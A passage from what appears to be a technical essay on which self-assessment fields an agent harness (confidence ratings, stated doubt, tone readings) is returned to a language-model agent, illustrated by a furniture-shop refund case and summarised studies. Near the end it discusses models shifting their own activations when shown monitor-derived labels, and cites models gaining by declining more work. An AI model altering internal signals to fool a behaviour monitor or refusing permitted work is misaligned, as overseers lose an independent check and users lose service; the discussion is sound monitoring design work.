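| Two ratings, kept | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The second rating clearly helped, but the method's F1 score is barely higher on ALFWorld than that of an agent that asks about every request, and well below it on WebShop. Such an agent would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. Accuracy, the share of requests that the agent handled correctly by asking or not asking, looks somewhat better for ALFWorld, at 68%, but was 49% for WebShop, no better than chance. GPT-5.1 was reluctant to ask in ALFWorld's household tasks. When it asked, the request was incomplete 94% of the time, but it asked about fewer than half of the incomplete requests.

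Better questions did not reliably lead to more completed tasks. On the modified ALFWorld tasks, average success was 41% with one rating kept in the history and 37% with two. DeepSeek asked questions about 93% of the incomplete requests, but its success rate fell from 56% to 23%. On WebShop, average success rose from 8% to 10%.

For the furniture shop, separating the two kinds of doubt is still useful because they have different remedies. If the agent doubts that its note is current, it should look up the policy, since the customer can't help with that. If it doesn't know whether "my sofa" means the one she bought five weeks ago or one from last year, it should ask her. It shouldn't ask for a purchase date that's already in the order record.

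### Risks of returning the record

#### Anchoring

A model tends to stick to what it has already written. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models answered a question, received advice, and could then change their answer. They changed it 33.2% of the time when their first answer was hidden and 17.2% of the time when it was visible. A further experiment gave evidence against the simple explanation that they were copying the visible answer. The study covers answers, not ratings, but a record of a confident wrong step usually contains both.

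Even accurate records can anchor an agent to past results. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examined agents that search for promising candidates using the results of earlier tests. When the researchers removed those results from the prompt and made them accessible only through a statistical tool, the agents explored more. Performance improved on some datasets and declined on others, probably because staying close to past successes works better on some and searching more widely works better on others.

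AUQ adds a risk because it replaces the original confidence rating with the one given after reflection. Reflection raised the model's confidence more than 90% of the time, and the increases were often larger in runs that failed. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation", in which the model starts out unsure, invents a plausible solution and becomes confident in it. The history for later steps then contains a rating of 0.90 and an explanation of how the model dealt with the problem, even if it didn't. Liu and colleagues cite similar findings for reasoning models, in which flawed reflection reinforced errors. The harness could reduce this risk by keeping the original doubt in the history until a tool result or the customer's reply resolves it.

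#### Persuasion

Asking for a confidence rating can also make a model easier to talk out of a correct answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, sent six models up to four rounds of persuasive messages against their answers to yes/no questions. Requiring the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 lowered their average resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell under every form of persuasion on every set. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, generally became more resistant, as did Mistral 7B on factual and medical questions.

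When a model eventually gave in, its confidence had usually declined from round to round. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a doubt may amplify it, or that the extra task may make it harder for the model to keep its answer, but they didn't test either explanation. The models are also much less capable than current ones. The study compared asking for ratings with not asking, so it can't show whether deleting the ratings afterward would help. Huang and colleagues advise separating uncertainty monitoring from answer writing. The shop could do this by requesting the rating in a separate call and keeping it out of the conversation, so that "confidence: 2 out of 5" isn't in the model's context when a customer insists that she has 60 days.

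#### Effort and length

Each extra field also gives the model more work. Matsnev looked at runs in which the agent with two ratings failed and the agent with one discarded rating succeeded. The first agent often wrote at length about whether the request was complete and then hardly justified its action. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution". Averaged over all models and benchmarks, success was 28.6% with one discarded rating, 27.8% with one kept and 27.0% with two kept. With roughly 2,500 runs per method, differences of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. The loss was much larger in some cases, such as on the simulated websites, where GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 30.4% to 19.2% when it had to give the second rating.

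The returned text also adds up, because the model reads it again at every later step. If each of $T$ steps adds $r$ tokens, the model reads

$$r \cdot \frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

extra tokens over the run. With 80 tokens per step and 50 steps, that is 98,000. The price may be modest, since many providers charge less for text they have already processed, but a longer context can also make the ratings worse. Matsnev cites a survey that found stated confidence becoming more inflated and less reliable as the context grows. The metacognitive harness also did worse when its retries included the full earlier reasoning.

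However, a compact record could replace a longer history. When Zhang and colleagues cut the history to a single step, AUQ still beat the plain agent by 5%. They take this as a sign that the stored ratings and explanations preserve useful information, but reflection may explain some or all of the difference.

### Which fields to return

The experiments cover only a small part of the sample record. Zhang and colleagues returned confidence and its explanation, and Matsnev added doubt about the request. Neither returned a list of the memories used or a tone reading, so we can't tell from their results whether those two fields would help. The recommendations in the table are therefore partly based on judgment.

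| Entry | Return it to the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the notes and any conflict between them | Yes | The agent can look up the current policy |
| Stated doubt | Yes, until something resolves it | It identifies what to check |
| Confidence in the draft | Only if a test shows a benefit | Results differ between models |
| Probability of "No" as first word | No | It depends heavily on the wording |
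| Note behind the draft | Only as a labeled guess | A second model inferred it |
| Tone reading | No; give an instruction instead | The reading doesn't tell the model what to change |
| Outcomes of similar cases | Yes, if the cases really are similar | The agent may learn when to be careful |

In Waites's demonstration, one added line let an agent report correctly that the harness had summarized its context, which gives some indirect support for returning information about memory. Similarly, the shop's agent can read an undated note without noticing that the date is missing, and a line such as "no date recorded" makes the omission visible. Retrieval quality signals such as the spread of search scores seem less useful to return, since the model would have to guess what a spread of 0.02 means for the refusal. Ordinary code can apply a threshold to them instead.

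A harness that returns a confidence number should also state what the number measures. AUQ asks for confidence in the current response, whereas *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the rating at each step as the chance that the whole task will succeed, given the history so far. The reason for this second definition is that long tasks often have several good next steps, so only the final outcome can show whether a rating was right. If the harness returns "0.55" without saying which kind of confidence it is, the model may mistake doubt about one search for doubt about the whole task. The same paper fills in 0.5 when a rating is missing or malformed, which is convenient for calculations. The harness should leave the field out instead, because a returned 0.5 would look like real doubt.

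Unlike ratings, past outcomes contain information that the model didn't produce itself. But when Barkan and colleagues offered models coding contracts, the models that profited from seeing their past results did so mainly by declining more work. Showing the shop's agent a list of refusals that staff overturned might likewise make it more hesitant about every refusal, including the correct ones.

Showing the agent its tone readings may change them. The emotion readings described earlier respond to the meaning of the text in the context, so a line stating that the "desperate" reading is high might itself raise the reading. The studies above did not test this. The neurofeedback experiments did show that models can shift their activations slightly when they see labels derived from them. If the shop uses a reading to detect bad behavior, it should keep that reading out of the agent's context so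 that the reading remains an independent check. For an ordinary style problem, the harness can turn the reading into a request, such as "Mention that store credit is available."

For the sofa, the harness might return only this: "Open question: was this a holiday purchase? The general note (March 2026) gives 30 days. The holiday note (no date) gives 60." This omits any rating, which the model might defend, and any description of the model's tone. The agent can look up the order and the current holiday policy, and the harness can then replace the question with what the agent found.
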